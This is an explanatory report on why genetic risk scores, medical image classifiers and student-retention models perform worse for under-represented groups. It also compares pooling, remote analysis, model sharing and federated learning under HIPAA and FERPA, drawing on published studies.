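Genetic disease models fail people missing from the data partly because a genome-wide association study (GWAS) often picks out a harmless variant that people tend to inherit together with the one that affects the disease. The harmless variant is a useful marker only if the two are usually inherited together, and how often that happens differs between populations. If their correlation is 0.9 in Europeans, the marker captures 0.9², or 81 percent, of the variation that the causal variant explains. If the correlation is 0.4 in another population, it captures only 16 percent. African populations have greater genetic diversity, and the correlations between their variants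 extend over shorter stretches of DNA, so markers chosen in Europeans often work poorly for them.

Prediction also depends on allele frequencies, which differ between populations. In a standard model, a variant with allele frequency *p* and effect *β* explains variation equal to 2*p*(1 − *p*)*β*². At a frequency of 30 percent this is 0.42*β*², but at 2 percent it is 0.039*β*², less than a tenth as much. A variant that is important in one population may therefore contribute little to prediction in another. A study of Europeans can miss variants that are rare in Europe but common elsewhere.

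Environment and health care also affect accuracy. If a hospital diagnoses diabetes late in one group, its records will understate how many people in that group have the disease. A score could then look inaccurate even if it had identified the right people.

### How much accuracy scores lose

Martin and colleagues drew wide attention to this problem in 2019. They found that polygenic scores were several times less accurate outside European populations, according to *Polygenic risk score translation across diverse populations* (2026). Newer studies still find large losses in accuracy. *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* (2025) covers 52 health, behavioral and social traits, and *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* (2026) covers five substance-use traits. The table shows the scores' average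 accuracy as a percentage of their accuracy in people of European ancestry.

| Ancestry | 52 health, behavioral and social traits | Five substance use traits |
|---|---|---|
| South Asian | 51% | not reported |
| East Asian | 37% | 22.5% |
| Latino or Indigenous American | not reported | 36.0% |
| African | 24% | 3.8% |

The East Asian figure for substance use covers only two of the five traits, because too few people had data on the other three. Even among people of European ancestry, the substance use scores were weak, explaining only 0.32 to 11 percent of the variation.

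In the study of 52 traits, differences in allele frequencies and correlations between variants explained 82 percent of the loss of accuracy for people of African ancestry, but only 34 percent for East Asian and 25 percent for South Asian ancestry. Much of the loss in the Asian groups must have other causes, such as differences in environment or in how variants affect a trait.

Averages for broad groups can also mislead. Oselu and colleagues note that a score's accuracy can differ sharply even between neighboring African populations. *Three open questions in polygenic score portability* (2026) reports that genetic distance from the original study's participants only weakly predicts a score's accuracy for an individual, and that socioeconomic measures predict it about as well. For type 2 diabetes, the scores' sensitivity rose with genetic distance. A hospital therefore cannot determine a score's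 accuracy from ancestry alone and should test the score on subgroups of its own patients.

### Who takes part in genetic studies

*Ancestry gaps in cardiovascular GWAS* (2026) reports that people of European ancestry made up 90.53 percent of all GWAS participants in mid-2025, and that the share of studies conducted mainly on this group had fallen by only 5 percent since the first such count in 2009.

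*Immigration and Mechanisms of Selection Bias in Electronic Health Record-Linked Genomics Research* (2026) reports that the median number of ancestry categories in studies of coronary artery disease, stroke and heart failure nearly tripled in four years, as more researchers used DNA data linked to health records. But a study can include several ancestries and still draw nearly all its participants from one.

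Keeping records separate cannot fully explain why most participants in genetic studies are of European ancestry. Genetic researchers often combine studies by exchanging summary results, such as each variant's estimated effect, without sharing individual records. This resembles federated learning, and it has not been enough to make the participants representative.

The All of Us program shows that deliberate recruitment can make genetic data more diverse under US law. *Genomic data in the All of Us Research Program* (2024) describes a release of 245,388 genomes, 46 percent of them from people in under-represented racial and ethnic minorities. The program holds the data centrally, and researchers typically got access to individual records 29 hours after first registering.

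New methods can make better use of small samples. BridgePRS, for example, builds a score from a large study of one ancestry, then adjusts the weights using a smaller study of another. Researchers have also developed federated methods for under-represented ancestries. All these methods still need DNA and health data from enough people in the missing group to adjust and test the score. Most hospital records contain no genome-wide DNA data, so a network may have to collect samples before it can train a genetic model, even if its hospitals already treat many patients from that group.

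## How image classifiers fail people missing from the data

Image classifiers often miss disease more frequently in groups that were rare in their training data. In some experiments, adding images of those groups closed the gap. But gaps can also come from wrong labels, different equipment, or a model's use of race or sex as a clue to disease, and more images do not necessarily fix those problems. The best-known tests, from 2017 to 2022, covered the software of that time. Tests from 2025 and 2026 still find gaps, though the groups that fare worse are not always the same.

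### How a classifier learns from labeled images

A digital image is a grid of numbers that record the brightness and color of each point. An image classifier turns those numbers into a score for each possible label, such as "malignant" or "benign". Developers train it on labeled images, as they do the readmission model. They don't specify which parts of the image matter, so training can give weight to the edge of a mole, the color of the surrounding skin or a ruler in the photograph, whichever lowers the error.

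Suppose a hospital tests a skin cancer classifier on 1,000 photographs, and one in ten shows a cancer.

| | Lighter skin | Darker skin | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cancers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Cancers found | 81 | 3 | 84 |
| False alarms | 40 | 2 | 42 |
| Accuracy | 94.6% | 91.0% | 94.2% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 30% | 84% |

The classifier misses seven of the ten cancers on darker skin despite an overall accuracy of 94.2 percent. Even its accuracy on darker skin looks good, because most of those photographs show no cancer and it rarely raises a false alarm. A subgroup test should therefore report sensitivity and false alarms for each group as well as accuracy.

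### Commercial face analysis in 2018

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that labeled faces as male or female. The faces came from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest), and the study counted types IV to VI as darker. The table shows the percentage of faces that each program got wrong.

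| Group | Share of portraits | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The programs misclassified 24 to 36 percent of the darker-skinned women in the 437 South African portraits and no more than 6 percent of any other group. The portraits had consistent lighting and poses and included both lighter- and darker-skinned people, so poor photographs do not fully explain the errors.

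Buolamwini and Gebru could not show that unrepresentative training data caused the errors, because the companies did not disclose their data. In two public collections of faces from the period, 79.6 and 86.2 percent of the faces were lighter-skinned, so a similar imbalance in the companies' data is plausible. They also suggest that skin color may not be the whole cause. Face shapes or styles of dress and hair more common among the darker-skinned women may have been rare in the training data.

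### Skin cancer in 2022

In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (2022), Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues collected 656 photographs of skin lesions that Stanford's clinics had biopsied. Light skin (types I and II) appeared in 208 photographs, including 49 of cancers, and dark skin (types V and VI) appeared in 207, including 48 of cancers. The other 241 showed skin tones in between. The researchers matched the light and dark groups by diagnosis, age and sex as closely as they could, then tested three well-known classifiers.

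| Classifier | AUC in earlier tests | AUC, light skin | AUC, dark skin | Sensitivity, light skin | Sensitivity, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 41% | 12% |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 69% | 23% |
| HAM10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 | poor | poor |

ModelDerm found about 20 of the 49 cancers on light skin and 6 of the 48 on dark skin. HAM10000 had the best AUC but classified most lesions as benign, because its cut-off for malignancy came from its original test images and did not suit the new ones. A hospital that adopts a shared model should check the cut-off as well as the AUC.

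Uncommon diseases explained part of the poor performance. All three classifiers did better when the researchers removed those diseases from the test, and ModelDerm's gap in AUC between light and dark skin disappeared. The gap remained for the other two, which were trained mostly on white patients, while ModelDerm was trained on both white and Asian patients.

The researchers then fine-tuned DeepDerm and HAM10000 by continuing their training on the study's own, more diverse photographs. DeepDerm's AUC rose to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and HAM10000's rose to 0.74 and 0.77. A few hundred well-chosen images were enough to close the gap. But the training and test photographs came from the same clinics, so the result might not hold at another hospital.

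*Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou, Voldrahalli and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, also tested three training methods designed to even out performance between groups without adding images. The AUC stayed at 0.60 to 0.62 on light skin and 0.45 to 0.50 on dark skin. This was a weak test because the training images had no skin-tone labels, so the researchers had to balance across image sources instead.

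### Chest X-rays in 2020 and 2021

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) varied the mix of men and women in the training data from the start, rather than fine-tuning a finished model with added images. They drew on 112,120 chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center and trained classifiers for 14 diseases on sets that were 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent female. The male and female images included equal numbers of cases of each disease, and the researchers repeated the experiment 20 times with different random selections.

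Classifiers trained on images of only one sex did worse on the other. When a sex made up 25 percent of the training images, the average AUC for that sex was significantly lower than with an even mix. Results with an even mix did not differ significantly from those of training on that sex alone. The same tendency appeared in a second collection, from Stanford, and with two other network designs. Because replacing images of women with images of men reduced both women's share and their number of images, the experiment cannot show which of the two mattered.

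Most large X-ray collections are fairly balanced by sex, with women usually supplying more than 40 percent of the images. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) still found performance gaps in classifiers trained on such collections. They trained a separate classifier on X-rays from each of three hospitals and a fourth on all of them pooled.

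| Source of X-rays | Images | Female | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 371,858 | 47.8% | 0.834 |
| Stanford Hospital | 223,648 | 40.6% | 0.805 |
| NIH Clinical Center | 112,120 | 43.5% | 0.835 |
| All three pooled | 707,626 | 44.9% | 0.859 |

The researchers measured the underdiagnosis rate, which is the share of patients with a disease whom the model labels "no finding". In Boston, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid. Black patients supplied 18.6 percent of the images, Hispanic patients 6.4 percent and Medicaid patients 9 percent. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women. The same groups had fewer false alarms, so the classifier was more likely to call them healthy, not just making more random errors on them.

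Pooling raised the average AUC, but the pooled classifier covered fewer diseases, so the scores are hard to compare. Women and patients under 20 still had the highest underdiagnosis rates. A federated model that perfectly matched this pooled one would have the same gaps.

The pattern was different at the NIH Clinical Center, where men and patients over 80 had the highest rates. That hospital admits only patients whose illnesses its researchers are studying, and its test set had just 37 images of patients over 80 with no finding.

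How much these gaps matter depends partly on the choice of measure. Among patients whom the classifiers called healthy, women and younger people were less likely to be ill than men and older people. When groups differ in how often they are ill, no imperfect classifier can equalize the underdiagnosis rate, the false alarm rate and the risk of illness after a "no finding" result at once. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues put underdiagnosis first because patients the model missed would wait longer if a hospital used it to set priorities.

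### Down syndrome in Congolese and Belgian patients

Adding training images of a group can raise a model's sensitivity for that group and still make the model less useful to it. Lumaka, Cosemans and colleagues (2017), in *Facial dysmorphism is influenced by ethnic background of the patient*, tested Face2Gene, a commercial program that compares a patient's face with those of people who have known genetic syndromes and lists the ten closest matches. They then retrained it with photographs of 55 African patients with Down syndrome and 55 without it. The table shows how often Down syndrome appeared in the top ten.

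| Patients tested | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Congolese, with Down syndrome | 7 of 19 | 18 of 19 |
| Belgian, with Down syndrome | 16 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| African, without Down syndrome | 0 of 54 | 46 of 54 |

Sensitivity for Congolese patients rose from 37 to 95 percent, but the program now listed Down syndrome for most African patients who did not have it. The researchers suspect that the training data included too few Africans with other syndromes or with no syndrome. A project that recruits a hospital for its cases of one disease should therefore also ask for images of similar patients without it.

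Face2Gene can succeed in some populations outside Europe. *Population-specific facial traits and diagnosis accuracy of genetic and rare diseases* (2023) reports that the software ranked Down syndrome first for every Colombian patient who had it, though its similarity scores varied more than for Europeans.

### Where the gaps stand in 2025 and 2026

Vision-language models learn from images together with text, such as X-rays and radiologists' reports on them. They do not need a separate disease label for each image, which could in theory make them less prone to biased labels. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested one such model, CheXzero, on X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

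On 666 X-rays from Stanford, CheXzero detected three conditions about as well as, or better than, three radiologists, with AUCs of 0.917 to 0.938. But its underdiagnosis gaps by sex, age and race were larger than the radiologists', especially between Black women and white men. The researchers also tested the model on 48 findings in 39,053 Spanish X-rays. For 31 findings, the underdiagnosis rate differed by more than 5 percentage points between women and men, and for 45, it differed by more than 20 points between adults up to 40 and those over 80. Some of these estimates are imprecise. The largest gap between the sexes, 24 points, was for a finding that appeared in only 102 images.

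*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (2025) combined 18 studies and found an average AUC of about 0.88. Accuracy tended to be higher on lighter skin, and performance dropped substantially in community clinics and on smartphone photographs.

Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, argue that researchers have put too much of the blame on skin tone. They trained one model on skin cancer images and used three existing models, then trained a simple classifier on each model's output without changing the model itself. They measured the effect of skin tone with Daneshjou and colleagues' photographs, and the effect of unfamiliar diseases with 6,517 images that mostly showed rashes, infections and other conditions besides cancer. They scored performance by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy for each category.

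| Model | Skin cancer collections | Unfamiliar diseases | Gap between best and worst skin-tone group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on skin cancer images | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| DermLIP (skin images and text) | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| MONET (skin images and text) | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| DINOv3 (general images) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.18 |

The skin-tone gap had no consistent direction. The cancer classifier did worst on the lightest skin and DINOv3 on the darkest. Unfamiliar diseases caused a much larger drop in performance, particularly for the cancer classifier.

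This comparison has limits. The skin-tone test had only 55 to 77 images per group. It also had two possible answers, while the disease test had seven categories, so their scores are on different scales. The simple classifiers had trained on photographs of all skin tones, so the test is closer to Daneshjou and colleagues' results after fine-tuning than before it. A gap of 0.10 to 0.18 is also still large for patients in the worst group.

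The study suggests that a project should look for partners who treat the missing diseases as well as the missing groups. The project may not need many images from them. With ten labeled images per disease category, DermLIP reached 0.41, compared with 0.19 for the cancer classifier.

### Wrong labels and different equipment

Collecting more images does not correct labeling errors that are more common for one group. Daneshjou and colleagues asked three dermatologists to judge biopsied lesions from photographs alone, which is how many developers obtain their labels. The dermatologists identified 72 percent of the cancers on light skin and 59 percent of those on dark skin. With such labels, 41 of every 100 cancers on dark skin would enter the training data as benign, and a dataset ten times larger would contain ten times as many of these errors. A subgroup test that used the same labels would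 miss the problem, because it would count the model as correct whenever the model repeated the dermatologists' mistakes.

Public image collections can have too few examples of some groups and unreliable labels. *FEDD* (2023) reports that Fitzpatrick17k, a set of nearly 17,000 skin images, has 3.6 times as many images of light skin as of dark skin, and that more than 30 percent of its disease labels may be unreliable.

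Labels can also depend on who assigns them. Lumaka and colleagues asked five African and five European clinicians to rate the faces of the same 127 African patients. The African clinicians chose "clearly dysmorphic" (having unusual features) 290 times, and the European clinicians chose it 222 times. In the chest X-ray collections, software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warn that this software may work less well for some groups and that doctors already underdiagnose some of the same patients, but they measured neither effect.

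Hospitals use different scanners, cameras and settings, which can leave distinctive marks on their images. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* (2023) describes models that predicted pneumonia by learning which hospital an X-ray came from. If one hospital treats sicker patients, a model can use the marks from its scanner to predict disease. A project that combines hospitals with very different disease rates could train the same flaw into its model.

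Equipment can also affect groups differently. *RadDiff* (2026) found that a model underdiagnosed Asian patients compared with white patients, and linked this to how hospitals took the X-rays rather than to anatomy. Equipment is less likely to explain DeepDerm's gap on dark skin, because the model's training data already included images from Stanford.

### Shortcuts based on race or sex

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. Race can become a shortcut because models can detect it in X-rays, which radiologists can barely do. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) ruled out several simple explanations for this ability. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and models could still identify race from X-rays of patients with similar body mass. Breast density predicted race with an AUC of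 0.54, compared with 0.81 for models using the mammograms.

Suppose a disease affects 20 percent of the men and 10 percent of the women in a training set, and a certain shadow on the lung multiplies the odds of having it by nine. For a man with the shadow, the odds rise from 0.25 to 2.25, a probability of 69 percent. For a woman, they rise from 0.11 to 1, or 50 percent. A model that takes sex into account like this and has a cut-off of 60 percent would flag the man but miss the woman, even though their X-rays show the same shadow. At a hospital where the disease is equally common in both sexes, the woman's lower score would be wrong.

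*Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (2025) tested this kind of effect in a newer type of scan that combines light and sound. The researchers trained classifiers on data in which the disease was equally common in both sexes, two or five times as common in men, or found only in men. They attribute the sex bias to shortcuts, but they had only 40 test cases.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays for *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. Models that encoded more information about age, race or sex tended to have larger gaps between groups. For age, the correlation was 0.82 when the task was to identify patients with no finding. This pattern is consistent with the models using that information, but does not prove that they did.

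Some training methods, including the GroupDRO method that had failed in the 2021 skin study, shrank the gaps on other X-rays from Boston with little loss of AUC. GroupDRO may have worked better in Boston because the researchers knew each patient's age, race and sex. But the improvement often did not carry over to other hospitals. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and patient trait, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. So every hospital that plans to use a shared model needs to run its own subgroup test, even if the model passed one where its developers trained it.

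### Whether privacy law shaped these collections

None of these studies shows that HIPAA made an image collection unrepresentative.

| Collection | Source and access | Likely role of HIPAA |
|---|---|---|
| Face analysis programs | Companies' undisclosed data | None for ordinary portraits |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Online atlases of skin disease | None in gathering images already online |
| HAM10000 and ISIC skin images | Public archives | Did not stop their release |
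| Three chest X-ray collections | Public under data use agreements | Did not stop release or pooling |
| DeepDerm's training data | Public images and two Stanford collections | Possible for the Stanford images |
| Face2Gene | A company's database of patients' faces | None for the Congolese patients |

*Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions* (2026) reports that darker skin is still significantly underrepresented in the public skin archives HAM10000 and ISIC. The X-ray collections were easy to pool but hard to test for racial gaps. When Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues did their study, the Stanford and NIH collections did not report race. For the Boston collection, the researchers had to get race and insurance data from a separate database, which lacked them for about 100,000 X-rays.

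Privacy may have played a larger role in dermatology, where Daneshjou and colleagues say most classifiers use private, siloed images. Until they released their own collection, no public benchmark included biopsy-proven cancers on dark skin. But they were able to publish it under HIPAA's Expert Determination method after four dermatologists checked the photographs for faces, tattoos, jewelry and other identifying details.

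Photographs for diagnosing genetic syndromes are harder to share because they must show the facial features used for diagnosis. A US hospital cannot include full-face photographs in a limited data set or a Safe Harbor release. Federated training would let the hospital keep the photographs, although it would still need authorizations or a waiver to use them for research.

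## Choosing between pooling, remote analysis, model sharing and federation

Institutions can combine what they know in four ways: central pooling, federated learning, remote analysis and model sharing. In remote analysis, researchers send code to run where the records are held and get back only checked results. In model sharing, institutions exchange finished models.

| | Central pooling | Remote analysis | Model sharing | Federated learning |
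|---|---|---|---|---|
| What leaves each site | The records | Checked results, such as totals | A finished model, once | Model updates, every round |
| Usual basis under HIPAA | A limited data set, de-identification or a waiver | A basis for analysis at the hospital, and results that identify nobody | A basis for local training, with the model's own status unsettled | A basis for local training, with the updates' status unsettled |
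| Usual basis under FERPA | An exception or de-identification | Results that identify nobody | A model that identifies nobody, or an exception | Updates that identify nobody, or an exception |
| Infrastructure | One secure system | A secure server at each site and staff to check code and results | Local training and a common data format | Compatible software, trained staff and a common format at every site |
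| Main privacy risk | One breach exposes every site's records | Someone combines many results to learn about one person | The model has memorized some records | Updates reveal records, with a new chance in each round |
| Small groups | Researchers can train and test on all the cases together | Researchers can count and compare, but small counts may be withheld | Each model learns from one site's cases | Training uses every site's cases, but small sites may get little weight |

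### Central pools of health records

Hospitals can pool patient records under HIPAA, as two very large pools show. In 2020 NIH set up the National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C) to study COVID-19 using ordinary hospital records. It grew to include more than 20 million patients from over 75 institutions. Each institution signed a data transfer agreement and sent a limited data set. Researchers sign a data use agreement and work inside a secure system that does not let them download patients' records.

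The software company Epic runs a commercial pool called Cosmos. Health systems that use Epic's record software contribute limited data sets, and by 2025 Cosmos covered roughly 300 million patients.

Pools this large can solve the problem of low counts. A group that makes up one patient in 1,000 would have about 20,000 people in N3C and 300,000 in Cosmos, compared with ten at the hypothetical hospital. Pooling can also reduce each site's work. N3C accepted records in four existing formats and converted them centrally, whereas in a federation every site must convert its own records to the common format before training starts.

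A large pool can still leave people out. Cosmos depends on hospitals that use Epic's software, and the Indian Health Service, which treats many Native Americans, has long used its own record system. A project that needs more Native American patients should check how many a pool includes before assuming its size will help.

### Four universities that shared models

Gardner and colleagues tested model sharing on the real records of four public universities, labeled A to D. The models predicted which first-year students would not re-enroll the next fall, using data such as grades, course load, test scores and major. The researchers spent a year putting the records into a common format, much of it matching similar fields and dropping fields that some universities lacked. Each university's records stayed separate, and only the parameters of finished models left the university.

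The researchers compared a model trained at each university with three alternatives:

- using one other university's model unchanged
- averaging the predictions of the other three universities' models
- adding all four models' predictions to the local records and training a new model on the result.

Averaging predictions differs from federated averaging, which combines parameters during training. The averaging also weighted each university's model equally. If the models from D, A and B estimated a student's risk of leaving at 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70, the average would be 0.50. Weighting the predictions by the universities' 30,000, 20,000 and 1,000 training records would give 0.39, because B's model would have little weight.

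Borrowing a single model was unreliable. In three of the 12 pairings, its AUC was significantly lower than the local model's, by 0.057 to 0.094. Averaging was safer, and its AUC did not differ significantly from the local model's at any of the four universities. Adding the other universities' predictions to a local model did not significantly improve it either.

The table shows the results when each university used the average of the other three models. The AUC gap is the highest group AUC minus the lowest.

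| University | Training records | Students who returned | Change in AUC from local model (95% range) | AUC gap, local model | AUC gap, averaged models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 80% | −0.022 (−0.053 to 0.009) | 0.140 | 0.122 |
| B | 1,000 | 57% | 0.025 (−0.097 to 0.147) | 0.311 | 0.255 |
| C | 20,000 | 94% | −0.050 (−0.109 to 0.009) | 0.121 | 0.083 |
| D | 30,000 | 98% | 0.003 (−0.126 to 0.132) | 0.321 | 0.364 |

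These results are encouraging for a university with no usable records, because it could borrow three models and might do about as well as if it had trained its own. But the ranges at B and D are wide enough that the study could have missed a loss of 0.1 in AUC, and at C the averaged models may well have been worse.

A university that borrows models should also choose its own risk cut-off. A model trained at D, where 2 percent of students left, will tend to give lower risks than one trained at B, where 43 percent left, and AUC does not measure this difference.

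Gardner and colleagues considered only methods in which universities share models once, because many universities may lack the resources to decide whether FERPA allows sharing and then arrange it. They did not test federated learning or train a model on pooled records, so nobody knows whether joint training would have done better than averaging at these universities.

### Whether silos harmed minority students

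This study gives little support to the idea that training at a single university mainly harms minority students. Local models did not consistently do worst for those students, and models from elsewhere did not consistently narrow the gap. The researchers divided students into four groups by sex and by whether the university counted them as an under-represented minority, a category that combines several racial and ethnic groups. They tested six models at each university, and in 17 of the 24 tests the AUC was lowest for women outside the under-represented minorities.

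The AUC gaps also stayed about the same with averaged models. They shrank at three universities and grew at D, but every change was smaller than the standard error of the gap. Gaps of this size are partly noise, especially at D, where few students left. The difference between the best and worst of four uncertain scores also tends to exaggerate the true gap.

The study is therefore evidence against the broad claim that a model built in one silo will serve minority students worst. It is much weaker evidence about groups that are nearly absent from the data, because under-represented minorities made up 14 to 40 percent of the training records at the four universities. Native American students made up 0.9 percent of University B's roughly 1,000 records, or about nine people. The study could not test groups this small separately, because measuring AUC requires both students who left and students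 who stayed.

AUC can also be high when a model underestimates risk for a whole group. A model might rank Hispanic students correctly against one another but give all of them risks that are too low. Their AUC would be good, but a cut-off shared by all students would miss many of the Hispanic students who needed help.

Averaging finished models is a weak remedy for a group that is small at every university. Gardner and colleagues got their best results from models with a penalty that pulls parameters towards zero, which keeps a model from reading too much into a few records. In a simplified case, the model's estimate of how much a group differs from other students is

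$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{n}{n + \lambda}\, d$$

where *n* is the number of students in the group, *d* is the average difference in their records, and *λ* is the strength of the penalty. If *λ* is 60, a university with 30 students from foster care will estimate only a third of the difference. If five such universities average their predictions, the estimate is still a third. A model trained on all 150 students with the same penalty would estimate 150/210, or 71 percent. Federated learning can come close to that figure, because every site's records help to adjust the same parameters.

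### Remote analysis at Concordia University

Sending code to the records avoids the question of whether a model update identifies anyone, as long as someone checks the results before releasing them. Fields, Islam and colleagues (2026) tried this at Concordia University Wisconsin in *A Privacy-Preserving Framework Using Remote Data Science for Inter-Institutional Student Retention Prediction*. Researchers at Concordia, Marquette University and Georgetown University each built a model to predict which Concordia students would return. The real data covered 720 students who started in 2021, of whom 192 left.

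The project used PySyft, free software from the nonprofit OpenMined, and two servers. One held made-up records and was open to the researchers. The other held the real records at Concordia and had no direct internet connection. The work went as follows:

1. Concordia generated made-up records with the same fields and permitted values as the real ones, such as a grade average between 0 and 4.
2. The researchers wrote and tested their code on these records.
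3. Concordia checked the code for malicious instructions, technical errors and outputs that could reveal a student's information.
4. An administrator moved the approved code to the secure server and ran it on the real records.
5. The researchers got back summary results, revised their models and submitted them again.

The made-up records had no statistical relationship to the real ones, so they could not reveal anything about Concordia's students. The team had also considered more realistic records that imitate the patterns in a data set. In a test on a public practice data set, models trained on such an imitation found 43 percent of the positive cases, compared with 87 percent for models trained on the original. Adding noise to protect privacy made the results even worse. At least with the methods the team tried, sharing imitation records is a poor replacement for any of the four routes.

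The three researchers' models performed similarly. In the table, precision is the share of students flagged as leavers who did leave, and recall is another name for sensitivity. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, and macro F1 averages the F1 scores for leavers and returners.

| Researcher's university | Precision, leavers | Recall, leavers | F1, leavers | F1, returners | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
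| Concordia | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.695 |
| Marquette | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.695 |
| Georgetown | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.690 |

The models missed about six in ten of the students who left. Their F1 scores for returners are much higher, but they are weak evidence of accuracy because 73 percent of the students returned, so a model that predicted that everyone would return would also score 0.85. The test set had only about 38 leavers, so the best and worst recall differ by about two students. The team expects that training on extra artificial examples of leavers would raise recall, but left that for later work.

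All three researchers used the same university's records, and the project used none from Marquette or Georgetown, although Fields and colleagues describe the results as consistent "across institutions". The similar scores show that outsiders can build a model without seeing the data, but they don't show that a model works at a second university or that combining universities helps a small group. Fields and colleagues also list Gardner and colleagues' study as federated, although the universities in that study did no joint training.

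Remote analysis requires people to review outputs, as well as servers. The Georgetown researcher asked for a separate output for each record, which might have let someone identify people in the data. Concordia's reviewer noticed this and added noise to the outputs before releasing them. The team also avoided neural networks, whose outputs can reveal more about the training data and would need closer review.

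OpenMined's *NAIRR Project on Privacy-Preserving Student Retention Research* reports that Fields first spoke with OpenMined in March 2024, Concordia's review board approved the project in January 2025, and the first model ran on the real records that April. The first installation of PySyft took more than two months, while a later one took two hours. OpenMined has an interest in promoting its own software, but it is frank about how much support the project needed. It says the next step is a project with records from several universities.

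### Remote analysis across several sites

Some analyses of several universities need only one set of totals from each. Suppose researchers want to fit a straight line that relates students' first-term grades, *x*, to the credits they complete in their first year, *y*. Each university sends its number of students and its sums of *x*, *y*, *x*² and *xy*. The researchers add up the universities' totals and calculate the slope:

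$$b = \frac{N\sum xy - \sum x \sum y}{N\sum x^2 - \left(\sum x\right)^2}$$

Here *N* is the total number of students across the universities. The answer is exactly the same as if the universities had pooled their records. Similar totals can be used to fit linear models with many fields, including fields that mark whether a student belongs to a small group.

Most predictive models have no such shortcut, because each training step depends on the result of the last one. Researchers could send training code to each university, average the resulting parameters and repeat, but that would be federated learning with a person checking every update. With five universities and 100 rounds, reviewers would have to make 500 checks. Fields and colleagues recommend remote analysis for projects with two to ten institutions. That seems reasonable for totals and model tests but harder to sustain for joint training.

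Checks that protect students can also hide small groups. SafeInsights, a national center for education research at Rice University, typically releases a figure only if it covers at least 10 to 20 people. The hypothetical university had nine dropouts who had been in foster care, too few to report under this rule. If five universities had nine each, all five might withhold their figures, even though the total of 45 would be large enough to release.

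### The status of SafeInsights

SafeInsights is a much larger attempt at remote analysis. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024) announced it as a five-year, $90 million project of the National Science Foundation. OpenStax, a nonprofit textbook publisher at Rice, leads the project. The project's executive director, JP Slavinsky, told EdSurge (2024) that "we're taking the researchers' questions to that data". Researchers write code using simulated records, and staff at the organization that holds the real records run the code and approve the results.

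When SafeInsights began, Rice University said that 80 partners and collaborating institutions would take part, including learning platforms with tens of millions of US students. The SafeInsights website lists Khan Academy, ASSISTments and Quill among its partners, but the data available to researchers appear to be much more limited. In July 2026, the data catalog in SafeInsights' *Knowledge Base* listed only OpenStax. According to SafeInsights' *Getting Started Guide*, the OpenStax data cover activity in its tutoring software and students' notes and highlights in its textbooks.

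As of December 2025, researchers could use SafeInsights to build predictive models and compare groups of students, but they could not combine data from several platforms in one study, which SafeInsights planned to allow later. Its guide still had placeholders for the expected review times, so researchers who depend on it should ask how long approval takes.

SafeInsights could help researchers study how first-generation students use an online textbook, if the textbook platform recorded which students were first-generation. It would not yet help five universities build a dropout model, which needs enrollment and grade records from all five. The Federation of American Scientists names the North Carolina Education Research Data Center as another system that brings analysis to the data. Researchers might not have to recruit each school if a center already holds many schools' records.

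### Federated learning on student data

No US schools or universities appear to run a live federation that trains models on student records. Recent studies mostly simulate a federation by dividing up data already collected in one place. These simulations can show whether the mathematics works, but they avoid the negotiations, incompatible records and legal reviews that a real network would face.

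In *Evaluating Federated Learning for At-Risk Student Prediction*, Tertulino and Almeida (2025) used public data from the Open University, a distance-learning university in the United Kingdom, and treated seven courses as separate institutions. A model trained on the pooled data had an AUC of 0.86, and two federated models had AUCs of 0.84 and 0.85.

The small loss is a good sign for federation, but the test was easy because all seven courses belonged to one university, which recorded the same data for each in the same way. The researchers also excluded students who withdrew, so the models predicted who would fail a course, not who would drop out. Some of the inputs appear to count students' clicks over the whole course, which an early-warning system would not yet have.

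The study does not examine small groups or report results by sex, disability or income. Its table of student characteristics describes a sample of ten people instead of all 32,593 in the data. The researchers say a trial across real institutions is still needed.

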